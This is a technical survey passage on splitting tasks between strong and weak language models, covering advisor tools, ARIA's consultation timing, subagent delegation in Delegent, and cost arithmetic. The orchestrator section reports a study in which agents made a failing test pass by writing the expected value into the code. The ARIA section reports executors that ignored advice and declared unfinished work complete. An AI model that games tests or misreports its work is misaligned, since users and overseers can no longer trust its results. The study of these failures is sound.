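A program makes more economic sense if it can be reused. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write programs for four whole sets of questions about what people know, believe and want. A typical question is whether a person in a story saw an object being moved, and therefore where they will look for it. The planner received 195 questions with their answers, wrote a program that called the weaker model, tested it on those questions and could revise it without limit. The finished program then ran unchanged on 3,900 test questions.

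The best program from many attempts raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. A typical program did less well, but every planner and setup that Qian and colleagues tried improved accuracy. The planner never saw the full test set, so it couldn't work out each answer in advance and put it in a prompt, as in the chairs problem.

The programs still took work away from the executor. Qian and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moving unreliable reasoning into code, sorting questions by type and enforcing the format of the answers, and less to getting the weaker model to reason for longer. In BigToM, one of the four sets, the best programs used regularities that let the questions be answered by applying rules. Part of the 0.91 is therefore due to the code rather than to GPT-5.4-mini.

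### Ordinary code as the executor

Since moving work into code helps this much, the next step is to let code execute the whole plan, as two systems do. Neither uses a weaker language model as executor, so they aren't splits in the sense used here, but they are a useful comparison. Code does exactly what the plan tells it to, so failures are much easier to trace.

The first is SPL, Gong's programming language for combining language models with mathematical software, described in *Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition* (2026). A model turns a problem into steps, each with an expression and an operation. To differentiate x⁴ − 2x² + 1, it would write `x**4 - 2*x**2 + 1|diff`. A mathematics program (SymPy or SageMath) carries out the steps, and the model then explains the result in prose.

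SPL logs a plan error if the plan is invalid, for example because it has the wrong number of steps, and a solver error if the mathematics software rejects a step. Gong tested ten models on 20 problems, three times each. Of the 600 runs that used the software, 395 completed every step, 173 ended in a solver error and 30 in a plan error. One small model, lfm2.5, produced 26 of the 30 plan errors.

These labels distinguish plans with the wrong structure from plans with the right structure but an unusable step. The second problem was nearly six times as common. The labels don't quite separate a planner's mistakes from an executor's, because an unusable step is also a mistake in the plan. The software typically rejects a step because the model wrote `^` for a power where Python expects `**`, used the wrong variable name or called for an operation that doesn't exist.

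Small formatting errors can also make an otherwise good plan fail. In a preliminary run, every plan from the model phi4 failed because phi4 wrapped it in code-block markers. Once Gong's software removed the markers automatically, phi4 completed 67% of its runs. Gemma 4 E2B, a model small enough for a laptop, completed 93%, more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 85%. Writing steps that a machine accepts seems to be a different skill from doing mathematics well.

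Gong goes too far in describing the completed runs as verified correctness. A run passed if all its steps ran, whether or not its result matched the known answer. A model that misread a problem and differentiated where it should have integrated could still pass. In the runs without the software, any non-empty reply counted as a pass, so the near-perfect scores don't show that the models did better by themselves.

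Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Programming*, did check the quality of the results. Their method is for problems that recur in similar form, such as planning delivery routes in the same region every day. The planner sees 64 examples and proposes what they have in common. It writes one program to measure that pattern and another to exploit it, then improves both over several rounds using 32 more examples. The finished program then solves new problems without any language model.

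In one test, the task was to find the shortest round trip through 320 cities, which always lay along two nearly parallel lines. The planner's program could go out along one line and back along the other, which takes little more than sorting the cities. It found the best route every time in about 0.2 milliseconds, whereas checking every possible route through that many cities would be infeasible.

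Koganti and colleagues ran the same procedure with two planners, GPT-5.2 and the smaller Gemma 4 31B, on 21 problem families covering seven kinds of problem. A quality score of 1 means the best possible solution, and an invalid solution scores 0.

| Kind of problem | GPT-5.2 as planner | Gemma 4 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network with few colours | 0.868 | 0.798 |
| Satisfying as many logical conditions as possible | 1.000 | 0.910 |
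| Finding many points in a network with no direct links | 0.992 | 0.982 |
| Finding a few points linked to all the others | 0.973 | 0.938 |
| Packing items that can be divided | 0.994 | 0.890 |
| Packing whole items under several limits | 0.973 | 0.740 |
| Finding the shortest round trip | 0.993 | 0.926 |
| All 21 families | 0.971 | 0.883 |

An ordinary processor runs the programs in both cases, so the whole difference of 0.088 comes from the programs themselves. The stronger planner, GPT-5.2, wrote better programs for every kind of problem, by 0.01 to 0.23. Its lead was largest for packing whole items, but Gemma's programs for that problem ran about ten times as fast.

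The planning procedure also affected quality. When Gemma wrote five programs independently and Koganti and colleagues kept the best, average quality was 0.826. The full procedure scored about 0.06 higher, even without a stronger model. In a separate test on seven families, average quality fell from 0.992 to 0.952 when GPT-5.2 skipped the step of proposing what the examples had in common. Nearly all of the loss came from two families. For one of them, a colouring problem with a repeating pattern, quality fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

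The stronger planner's advantage almost disappeared on some much larger problems from a 2025 programming competition. The task was again to find a small set of points linked to all the others, but the networks had up to four million points. GPT-5.2's program needed 231,595 points on average and took 2.9 seconds, while Gemma's needed 231,667 and took 6.0 seconds. The competition entries found sets about 3% smaller but took 75 to 125 times as long as GPT-5.2's program.

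Producing a program with GPT-5.2 took an average of 767,000 tokens for each family of problems. That is a lot for one delivery route, but spread over a hundred thousand routes it comes to about eight tokens each. The saving depends on the problems staying the same, and Koganti and colleagues leave open how well the programs would work if the problems changed.

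## Advice from a stronger model during the work

A plan written in advance, whether in prose or as a program, covers only the difficulties its planner foresaw. A stronger model can also act as an advisor, which reads the weaker model's progress at certain points during the work and suggests what to do next.

In the invoice example, suppose the executor converts the stored time to the customer's time zone. This causes a test of the tax report to fail, because the report reads the same stored time. The original plan's only instruction for this case was to repair anything the change broke. An advisor with access to the failed test could instruct the executor to leave the stored time alone and convert a copy when the export module writes the date.

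This design brings two new difficulties: choosing when to ask, and getting the executor to act on the answer.

### Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic released a ready-made version for its Claude models on 9 April 2026. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a smaller model (Sonnet or Haiku) that calls the tools, reads the results and writes the output. When the smaller model faces a decision it can't reasonably make alone, it consults the larger Opus, which replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop.

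Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the documentation for developers, sets out what happens in a call:

1. The executor calls the advisor like any other tool, but the call carries no question. Its input is always empty, so the executor chooses only the moment.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the full transcript: the developer's instructions, the list of tools, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn.
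3. The advisor, which has no tools, reasons and writes its advice. The server discards the reasoning.
4. The executor continues with the advice in its context.

When the advisor gets the whole transcript, the executor doesn't have to describe its problem, which it would probably do badly if it had misunderstood the problem. But the advisor can't open a file that the executor never read.

Anthropic bills each model's tokens at that model's own price. The advisor has to read the transcript, and its advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long, or 1,400 to 1,800 with the reasoning. At Fable 5.2's prices, 1,600 tokens of output cost 6.4 cents, while reading a 50,000-token transcript costs 40 cents. Output therefore costs more than reading only if the transcript is shorter than about 8,000 tokens or the server has cached most of it, although Anthropic calls output the advisor's largest cost. Caching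 makes repeated reading cheaper, but Anthropic finds that it saves money only from about the third call in a conversation.

The tool was still in beta in December 2026, but Anthropic had changed it in several ways:

- Developers can choose from more models. Fable can now advise, Opus can now be the executor, and two models of equal capability can be paired. The advisor must be at least as capable as the executor.
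- The optional limit on advisor calls now covers a whole turn of the conversation, which can include several requests to Anthropic's server. The launch post described it as a limit per request.
- Advice from the newest Opus model reaches the developer in encrypted form. The executor can read it, but the developer can't, and so can't check it for answer leakage or compare it with what the executor did next. Opus 4.8 still returns readable advice.

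The advisor tool also works in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, users there can't limit the number of calls or force one, but they can ask for a consultation in their prompt. Claude Code also has a simpler setting, `opusplan`, in which Opus plans and Sonnet then carries out the work without further help.

### What Anthropic measured

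Anthropic's best-known result comes from SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software repairs in nine programming languages. Over five trials, Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 alone and cost 11.9% less per task.

The two setups differed in more than the advisor, however. Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, which lets the model reason before it acts. With the advisor, Anthropic turned thinking off and added a prompt on when to ask for advice. Some of the saving may therefore come from Sonnet's shorter output. The advice itself added more than 2.7 points of accuracy if turning thinking off hurt Sonnet, or less if the new prompt made Sonnet work more carefully. A run of Sonnet with neither thinking nor an advisor would help to separate these effects.

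The comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0 has fewer confounding differences, because thinking was off in every run and neither advisor setup used the special prompt. Sonnet with an Opus advisor scored higher than Sonnet alone and cost less per task. So an advisor can lower the total cost even when the executor's thinking setting stays the same. Anthropic's explanation is that an executor with good advice makes fewer tool calls and re-sends its history fewer times.

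The largest gain came on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with advice from Opus 4.6, both with thinking off. Each question had only one attempt, but a 21.5-point difference over so many questions is far too large to be chance. Haiku with the advisor cost more than Haiku alone. It scored 29% lower than Sonnet 4.6 alone and cost 85% less. The answers are short facts, so Opus may sometimes have recognized the answer in the transcript and told Haiku, but the scores can't show how often that happened.

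In a later test with newer models, Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 advisor came within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, at 63% of the price, according to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost...* reports the score as about 92% of Fable's and adds that Sonnet consulted Fable roughly once per task.

The pair reached 92% of Fable's score, but without Sonnet's score alone, we can't calculate how much of the gap between the two models the advice closed. For example, if Fable scored 80% alone, the pair scored 73.6%. The advice then closed 36% of the gap if Sonnet scored 70% alone, or 79% if Sonnet scored 50%.

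Another way to save money is to run the strong model at a lower effort setting, so that it reasons less. Anthropic generally recommends starting with the most capable model and adjusting the effort, because capable models often need fewer steps and can cost less per task. Anyone considering an advisor should therefore also test the strong model alone at low effort.

### Getting the executor to ask

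With Anthropic's tool, the executor determines when to call the stronger model. According to the documentation, executors tend to call it too rarely, especially on coding tasks. Anthropic recommends an early call, after the executor has looked at a few files but before it commits to an approach, and on difficult tasks another at the end, once the transcript contains the edits and test results.

Prompting the executor to consult the advisor more often had mixed effects. Anthropic tried sending a short reminder before the executor's second turn if it hadn't yet consulted the advisor. This raised the pass rate by about 7 percentage points with Haiku 4.5, made no measurable difference with Sonnet, and slightly lowered the pass rate with Opus.

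A reminder can also make the executor call the advisor too early. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku called the advisor immediately in 98% of the attempts that included the reminder, when there might be little in the transcript to advise on. On workloads where the executor normally first called the advisor at turn 7 or later, a reminder at turn 2 was associated with a 3 to 4 point drop in performance.

Anthropic also tested a prompt that required Haiku to consult the advisor before its first change to any file. Haiku's pass rate rose by about 7.5 points on a coding benchmark, but a close variant of the prompt lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a web-browsing benchmark. These are a vendor's internal tests, which Anthropic describes only briefly, but they suggest that the best time to consult the advisor depends on both the executor and the kind of work.

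### ARIA, a separate controller for consultations

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) present ARIA, a system that uses a small table to decide when to consult the advisor. They trained the table on the outcomes of earlier runs and left both language models unchanged. They didn't leave the decision to the executor because language models are poor at locating their own mistakes and at judging how confident they should be.

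Sowietzki and colleagues, who work at ETH Zurich, built ARIA on Magentic-One, an agent framework in which an orchestrator (itself a language model) gives the executor its instructions. ARIA can call the advisor at three kinds of moment, known as contact points:

- before the executor's next instruction
- when progress has stalled and the orchestrator is about to replan
- just before the system delivers its final answer.

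At each contact point, ARIA can consult the advisor. The advisor reads the task and the full record of the work, then recommends next steps, which go into the executor's next instruction or the new plan. Before delivery, the advisor instead reviews the finished work, and if it judges the work to be off track, the system allows one more round of revision. ARIA can consult the advisor at most four times per task.

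The table doesn't use the content of the work. It describes each situation with three pieces of information:

| Information | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Position in the task | Frame (the first contact point), explore (the next two), reason (any later one), deliver (just before the final answer) |
| Latest output from running something | None, clean, error |
| Earlier advice on this task | No, yes |

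These values give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. If the executor on the invoice task reached its fifth contact point with a failed test and no advice so far, the state would be "reason, error, no". "Clean" means only that no error message appeared, so an executor that converted every date to the wrong time zone could still be in a clean state.

Sowietzki and colleagues trained the table to maximize a return, which is a score for the whole task minus a price for every consultation:

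G = Y − λ × (c / D) × N

Y is 1 if the system solved the task and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of consultations. The average cost of one consultation is c, and D is the average amount the system would spend per task if it consulted at every contact point. λ determines how heavily the cost counts, and the main experiments set it to 0.10.

On SWE-bench, c was 4.9 cents and D was 16.6 cents, so each consultation subtracted about 0.03 from the return. With three consultations, a solved task scored 0.91 and a failed task scored −0.09. Everything else being equal, a consultation is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points.

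For each state, the table stores the average return after consulting and the average return after staying silent. Both averages subtract the price of consultations from that point on, but not of earlier ones, which are already paid for. During training, ARIA usually took the option with the higher average, but to try both it chose at random 40% of the time at first, falling to 10%. It learned each table from about 150 to 160 runs on one benchmark. In testing, ARIA always took the option with the higher average and stayed silent in any state it hadn't seen in training.

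The executor was Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort (both preview versions). Pro's basic price per token was four times Flash's. Because the two ran at different effort levels, the performance gap between them reflects effort as well as the models. Flash at high effort might have closed some of that gap without an advisor, but Sowietzki and colleagues didn't test this.

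### How ARIA compared with the alternatives

The tests used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 40 from the telecom part of τ²-bench. None of these tasks appeared in training. Each entry below gives the share of tasks solved and the model cost of one pass through the test set, averaged over three runs.

| Method | What Pro does | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
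|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | Nothing | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Pro alone | The whole task | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |
| FrugalGPT | Takes over if Flash's result gets a low score | 31.3%, $22.61 | 22.0%, $11.10 | 78.3%, $7.02 |
| RouteLLM | Does tasks that a router assigns to it in advance | 30.0%, $25.03 | 28.0%, $21.66 | 88.3%, $9.61 |
| AutoMix | Takes over if Flash's result fails a self-check | 52.0%, $59.68 | 22.0%, $16.51 | 97.5%, $24.98 |
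| Plan | Advises once, at the first contact point | 24.0%, $10.90 | 24.0%, $11.34 | 70.0%, $5.69 |
| Heuristic | Advises at the start, at the end and when work stalls | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| Always | Advises at every contact point, up to four times | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| LLM-Router | Advises when the orchestrator asks | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
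| Random | Advises at random contact points | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| ARIA | Advises when the table favours it | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |

ARIA closed 68% of the gap on SWE-bench, 44% on Terminal-Bench and 81% on τ²-bench, and cost 35% to 48% as much as using Pro alone.

If Pro did a random share of the SWE-bench tasks and Flash did the rest, Pro would have to do about 68% of them for the two to solve 48%, at a total cost of about $35. ARIA got the same result for $22. FrugalGPT and RouteLLM cost slightly more on SWE-bench than random splits with the same success rates. AutoMix solved more tasks there than ARIA but cost more than Pro alone, because Flash made a full attempt at every task and about 70% of the tasks then went to Pro as well.

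The costs listed for ARIA leave out training. If each of the roughly 150 training runs for SWE-bench cost as much as a test run, training one of ARIA's tables cost about $66. Each table applies only to the kind of work it was trained on, so training one is a small expense for a company that repairs thousands of bugs but a poor investment for someone with twenty varied tasks.

Heuristic, which applies Anthropic's advice about when to consult the stronger model, needs no training and did nearly as well as ARIA on some of the tests. On Terminal-Bench, both succeeded on the same number of attempts, although each succeeded on 12 that the other failed. ARIA led by 6.7 points on SWE-bench, or 10 of the 150 attempts, and by 10 points on τ²-bench.

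### How much the timing adds

Because Random used the same advisor and asked about as often as ARIA, it helps to separate the value of having advice from the value of getting it at the right time:

| | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Gain from advice at random moments | 10.0 points | 9.4 points | 13.3 points |
| Further gain with ARIA's timing | 20.0 points | 4.0 points | 7.5 points |

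On SWE-bench, two-thirds of ARIA's improvement came from its timing. Random asked for advice slightly less often than ARIA, 2.53 times per task compared with 2.78, but that difference is too small to explain the 20-point gap between them. The evidence from the other benchmarks is weaker. On Terminal-Bench, both methods' scores varied by about 5 points between runs, more than the 4-point difference between the methods. On τ²-bench, Random received 12% less advice than ARIA.

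Consulting the advisor once, at the start, did little. On SWE-bench it raised the success rate from 18.0% to 24.0%, or three more tasks out of 50, and results varied by 7 points between runs. On τ²-bench the rate fell from 72.5% to 70.0%. The executor hasn't tried anything at that point, so the advisor has little information beyond the task description. These results fit Anthropic's advice to let the executor look around first, though a single early plan helped more in another study, discussed in a later section.

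ARIA made more than half of its SWE-bench consultations just before delivery, and none of the three tables trained on that benchmark consulted at the first contact point. Sowietzki and colleagues used the random choices in training to estimate the effect of consulting in each state. When the output was clean and there had been no earlier advice, consulting before delivery raised the estimated chance of success by 54 percentage points. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 15 to 85 points, but the estimates for other delivery states on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench were also positive. On SWE-bench, the advisor may therefore have helped mostly by reviewing finished work and allowing another round of revision when the review was bad.

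This would also explain why Always did so poorly on SWE-bench. The consultation rates imply that a typical SWE-bench task had five or six contact points, so a system that asks at the first four has usually run out of consultations by the time the work is ready for review. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit from four to ten, the success rate of Always rose from 34.0% to 54.7%, which is higher than ARIA's, at a cost of about $28, a quarter more than ARIA. Asking at every opportunity is therefore reasonable on SWE-bench for anyone willing to pay the difference, but not on every benchmark. The same change added only 4 points on Terminal-Bench and lowered the success rate on τ²-bench.

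The best times to ask for advice were different on τ²-bench, where 82% of ARIA's consultations came mid-conversation. A customer-service agent changes the customer's account or phone settings as it goes, so a review at the end may come too late. Mistakes on τ²-bench also rarely produce an error message, so an agent that asked only after a visible failure would miss most of them.

The table's exact contents are less reliable than its overall results. Tables trained separately for the same benchmark often differed on individual states. The only state in which nearly all nine tables (three per benchmark) prescribed a consultation was just before delivery, when the output was clean and advice had already been given. Raising λ, the penalty on consultations, from 0.10 to 0.35 was a poor way to save money. ARIA then consulted 2.03 times per SWE-bench task and cost 15% less, but its success rate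 fell from 48.0% to 34.0%. Sowietzki and colleagues recalculated the table for λ = 0.35 from the original training runs instead of training a new one, so the drop might be smaller with proper retraining.

### When the orchestrator decides

LLM-Router is the version closest to letting the models decide when to consult the advisor. The orchestrator already chose which agent should act next, and in this version it could also choose the advisor, up to four times per task. On average, it did so only 0.41 times per task on SWE-bench, 0.61 on Terminal-Bench and 0.48 on τ²-bench.

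It also made most of its requests late in the task. On SWE-bench, 77% came in the final third, compared with 47% of ARIA's. On τ²-bench, the figures were 76% and 7%.

The few requests the orchestrator made still seem to have been useful. On τ²-bench, the success rate was 15 points higher than Flash's alone and the cost only $1.09 more. On SWE-bench, the success rate was slightly above Random's with about a sixth of the consultations. The orchestrator's main fault seems to be missing many other occasions when advice would have helped. Anthropic has also seen executors ask too rarely, though with different models and prompts.

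### When the executor ignores the advice

The executor didn't always use the advice it received, even when the timing was good. Sowietzki and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the failed runs and assign each a main cause from a list of 14. When Flash worked alone on SWE-bench, failure to check the work properly was the main cause of 86% of failed runs. With ARIA, that share fell to 34%, and ignored advice became the most common cause, at 58%.

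ARIA failed 78 of its 150 SWE-bench attempts, about 45 of them mainly because the executor ignored the advice. Pro alone solved 21 more attempts than ARIA, so ARIA would have matched it if following the advice had made 21 of those 45 succeed. Some of the advice was probably wrong or too hard for Flash to carry out, so the number of attempts lost by ignoring it is unknown.

Part of the increase occurs because the share of one kind of failure rises when another becomes rarer. But ignored advice also became more common in absolute terms. With Random, it accounted for 16% of the failures, or about 17 attempts. This is probably because ARIA asked for advice most often just before delivery, when the executor had already treated the task as finished and was most likely to ignore the answer (36% to 40% of the time). On τ²-bench, where most of the advice came earlier, the rate stayed below 7%.

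A human check of 40 failed runs supports the general finding, though not the exact percentage. The human identified the same main cause as the model in 35 of the 40 runs, but in only 7 of the 10 ARIA runs. In every checked run where the advisor's last review found the work off track, the executor had received the relevant advice but corrected nothing and declared the task complete.

Ignored advice was not the main cause of any of LLM-Router's SWE-bench failures. An orchestrator may be more willing to use advice it asked for, which would favour letting the models choose when to ask. But the orchestrator seldom asked, so the result may just reflect that most of its runs contained no advice to ignore.

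Anthropic's suggested prompt for coding tasks addresses the same problem. It instructs the executor to take the advice seriously and warns that "a passing self-test is not evidence the advice is wrong", because the test may not cover the problem the advisor raised. If the executor has found evidence that contradicts the advice, the prompt instructs it to consult the advisor again before deciding which to follow. Anthropic reports that Claude generally follows the advisor's guidance but gives no figures. Researchers have also tried training an advisor for one particular executor, so that the advice suits that model.

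## A stronger model that leads and hands out subtasks

An orchestrator is a strong model that, unlike an advisor, runs the task itself and hands out pieces of it to weaker models, called subagents.

The invoice repair might then go like this:

1. The strong model reads the bug report and decides what it needs to know before changing anything.
2. It writes a brief for a subagent: find every place in the code that reads the stored invoice time, change nothing, and report the files and line numbers in at most 150 words.
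3. The harness starts the weaker model in a new context, which holds the brief and the tool descriptions but none of the strong model's conversation. The subagent searches the code and opens a dozen files.
4. The subagent writes its report, and only the report enters the strong model's context.
5. The strong model looks at one or two of the lines named in the report and edits the export module itself. It then sends out a second brief, to run the tests and report any failures.

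The strong model never reads the search results, irrelevant files or test logs. A report of about 200 tokens from the weaker model might replace 40,000 tokens of reading, whereas an advisor has to read the executor's whole transcript at every call.

In exchange, the strong model no longer sees how the subagent reached its findings. It can open the files listed in the report but can't tell whether any are missing, so if the subagent overlooked the tax report, the list would look just as complete. Reports can also be false. Mane built a task where an honest attempt would end in a failing test. In 10 of 13 setups, all using models from one family, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected value into the code. If the strong model reread everything to guard against this, it would repeat the subagent's reading, which Mane calls the "verification tax". Reading only the finished change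 takes much less work, since it is usually far shorter than the material that went into it.

### The cost of re-reading

Because an agent re-sends its context at every step, a run costs roughly this much, leaving output aside:

cost = sum over all steps of (context length × price per input token)

If the context starts at s tokens and grows by g tokens per step, the model reads this many tokens in N steps:

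tokens read = N × s + g × N × (N − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task with twice as many steps can cost nearly four times as much.

Suppose a task takes 40 steps, with a context that starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per step. A strong model working alone reads 2.36 million tokens. If 30 of the steps instead go to subagents, as three subtasks of 10 steps each, the strong model keeps 10 steps and uses three more to write the briefs. If each brief and its report together add 2,000 tokens, the strong model reads 416,000 tokens, 82% less than before. Each subagent starts at 20,000 tokens and reads 290,000 over its 10 steps, for a total of 870,000 across all three.

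The table prices this example at the rates that Lingwei Gu and Jimmy Lin used for their system Delegent. The strong model costs $2 per million new input tokens and $0.10 per million cached tokens. The cheap model costs $0.039 and about $0.004, respectively.

| Arrangement | Tokens read | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 2,360,000 | $4.72 | $0.42 |
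| Strong model leads, strong subagents | 1,286,000 | $2.57 | $0.43 |
| Strong model leads, cheap subagents | 1,286,000 | $0.87 | $0.13 |

Without caching, separate contexts nearly halve the cost even when the same model does all the work, because no context grows very long. With caching, that saving disappears, because re-reading is already cheap and each new subagent has to load its first 20,000 tokens at full price (less if the subagents share a cached opening). The remaining saving, about 69%, comes from the weaker model's lower price.

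*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., COLM 2026) measured the cost of running eight models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, four times each. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study added up the cost of new input, output, cache writes and cache reads at each step. Cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work, although they have the lowest price per token.

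They also counted how Sonnet's steps were divided:

| Phase | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| Setting up and reproducing the bug | 10% |
| Exploring the code | 30% |
| Fixing | 34% |
| Validating the fix | 17% |
| Closing and summarizing | 10% |

Exploring and validating are the easiest phases to hand out, and together they make up 47% of the steps, so handing out 30 of 40 steps is optimistic for bug repairs of this kind. If the strong model handed out only 19 of the 40 steps, again as three subtasks, it would still read 44% as many tokens as it would working alone.

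It is hard to tell in advance whether a subtask is worth handing out. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same task four times, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. They also asked the models to predict their own token use. The predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were usually too low.

### Delegent

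Delegent is built on Claude Code, which can already start subagents. Gu and Lin placed a relay between Claude Code and the models. The relay sends calls from the main conversation to a strong model and calls from subagents to a small one. Nobody has to train a model or a router, so either model can be replaced.

For search tasks, Delegent adds a tool for handing a subagent one focused question at a time. The subagent has up to 80 steps to search and read documents, then returns an answer, its evidence with sources, and a confidence level. The harness checks whether each piece of evidence appears word for word in the cited document. This catches invented quotations without the strong model having to read the document, but it can't show that the subagent drew the right conclusion.

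The main tests used GPT-6.1-Sol at high reasoning effort as the strong model. Gu and Lin paired it with Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on one workstation graphics card, and with MiniCPM5-2B, which is small enough for a laptop. The coding tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks. The 694 search questions came mostly from benchmarks that require an agent to find several documents.

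The baseline used the same harness but sent every call to Sol, including those from subagents. Costs are what Sol's provider charges per task, with caching, and exclude the small model.

| Tasks | Sol alone | Sol with the 27B model | Sol with the 2B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | 46 solved, $0.244 | 46 solved, $0.108 | 47 solved, $0.129 |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 solved, $0.617 | 63 solved, $0.227 | 62 solved, $0.274 |
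| DeepSWE (50) | 29 solved, $2.110 | 29 solved, $0.704 | 30 solved, $0.712 |
| Search (694) | 663 correct, $0.091 | 663 correct, $0.037 | Not tested |

With the 27B model, Sol's cost fell by 67% on DeepSWE and by 59% on search. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy, but across all 175 coding tasks combined, Sol solved 138 alone, 138 with the 27B model and 139 with the 2B model.

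Renting the 27B model at one provider's prices would add about 10 cents to the cost of a DeepSWE task, bringing the total to 38% of the cost of using Sol alone. On the shorter SWE-bench Verified tasks, the total would be 57%. Using the 27B model also increased the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38 and roughly doubled the time for short tasks.

Search savings were larger when Sol would otherwise have had to read more. In one set of questions, Sol could search the document files with a command that returns only the matching lines, and the cost fell only to 63%. In the other sets, the search engine returned whole documents, and the cost fell to between 25% and 31%.

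### Where Delegent's savings came from

Delegent gives the strong model a short instruction, which matters about as much as the choice of subagent. For coding, Delegent tells the model to delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself. It also limits reports to 150 words, forbids a separate task list, and tells the model to check any fact its fix depends on, because reports can be wrong.

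Gu and Lin tested the instruction on the 50 DeepSWE tasks with different subagents:

| Subagents | Instruction | Tasks solved | Sol's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| 27B model | No | 28 | 55% |
| 2B model | No | 22 | 51% |
| Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| 27B model | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| 2B model | Yes | 30 | 34% |

The paper credits the instruction with about three-fifths of the saving and the 27B model with two-fifths, but that split depends on which is counted first. The paper starts with the instruction, which lowers the cost from 100% to 60%, and then adds the 27B model, which lowers it to 33%. Starting with the 27B model would give it two-thirds of the credit. In either order, the instruction cuts the cost at that point by 40% and the 27B model cuts it by 45%, so the two contribute about equally.

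Some of the instruction's effect has little to do with delegation. Without it, Sol made 23 calls per task to maintain a task list and message its subagents. In Delegent, nearly all of those calls disappeared, and Sol ran the tests once or twice per task instead of about eight times.

The instruction affected accuracy most clearly with the 2B model. Without the instruction, Sol solved seven fewer tasks with that model than it did alone. Adding the instruction eliminated this loss, presumably because Sol stopped relying on the 2B model for work that model couldn't do. On a sample of 30 DeepSWE tasks, the 27B model alone solved only five and the 2B model solved none. As subagents they did almost equally well, though the 2B model needed more calls and edited source files in 9 of its 50 runs.

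Per DeepSWE task, the 27B subagents made about 24 code searches, read about 30 files or parts of files and ran the tests 12 times. Sol still read and edited code about as often as before. Delegent differs from the splits in which a strong model plans and a weak one carries out the plan, because Sol does the hardest part of the execution and produces the final output. The results are good evidence that a weak model can find code and run tests for a strong one, but they don't show that it could write the code from the strong model's plan.

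*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) tested delegating exploration and delegating coding. In its main benchmark, agents rebuild a program that they can run but whose code they can't see. GPT-5.6 Sol led, and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna did the subtasks. When Luna explored the program before Sol wrote any code, the team scored higher than Sol alone. Its improvement over Sol alone was 47.5% of what an all-Sol team achieved, for 13.9% of the added cost. When Luna wrote the code, the team scored lower than Sol alone and cost more.

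However, the best work to hand out depends on the task. On a smaller benchmark that supplies the layout of the code in advance, delegating the coding helped most. Small models can also act successfully under close direction. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, a 2026 study of agents that operate desktop software, an Opus 4.6 manager raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-4B from 25.0% to 58.3%. That test had only 36 tasks, and because it didn't include Opus working alone, we can't tell how much of the gap between the two models was closed.

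The savings also depend on how the orchestrator works. Gu and Lin repeated the DeepSWE test with Claude Opus 5.5 as the orchestrator, and the cost fell only to 69% of what Opus cost working alone. Alone, Opus planned before acting and took 18 turns per task in its main conversation, compared with Sol's 84, so it had less routine work to delegate.

### One model in both roles

Planning and executing in separate contexts can improve results even without a weaker model. In a single context, search results, error messages and failed attempts accumulate, and the model may lose track of the goal or an important fact. Executing in a separate context keeps this material out of the planning context.

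Sompalle (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, a paper at an ICLR 2026 workshop, compared three arrangements of GPT-4o on MCPBench, a benchmark for agents that use tools:

- one agent that planned, acted and kept its own memory
- a partial split, with a separate planner and executor that shared a memory
- a full split, in which planner, executor and memory were all separate.

Each arrangement attempted 15 tasks at each of six levels of distraction, from 6 to 25 distractors. All three finished every task, so they are compared on speed and on quality, scored from 0 to 10.

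| Measure | One agent | Partial split | Full split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with 6 distractors | 71 s | 108 s | 189 s |
| Time with 25 distractors | 231 s | 244 s | 260 s |
| Increase | 3.24 times | 2.26 times | 1.38 times |
| Accuracy of tool inputs | 8.08 | Not the best | 7.12 |
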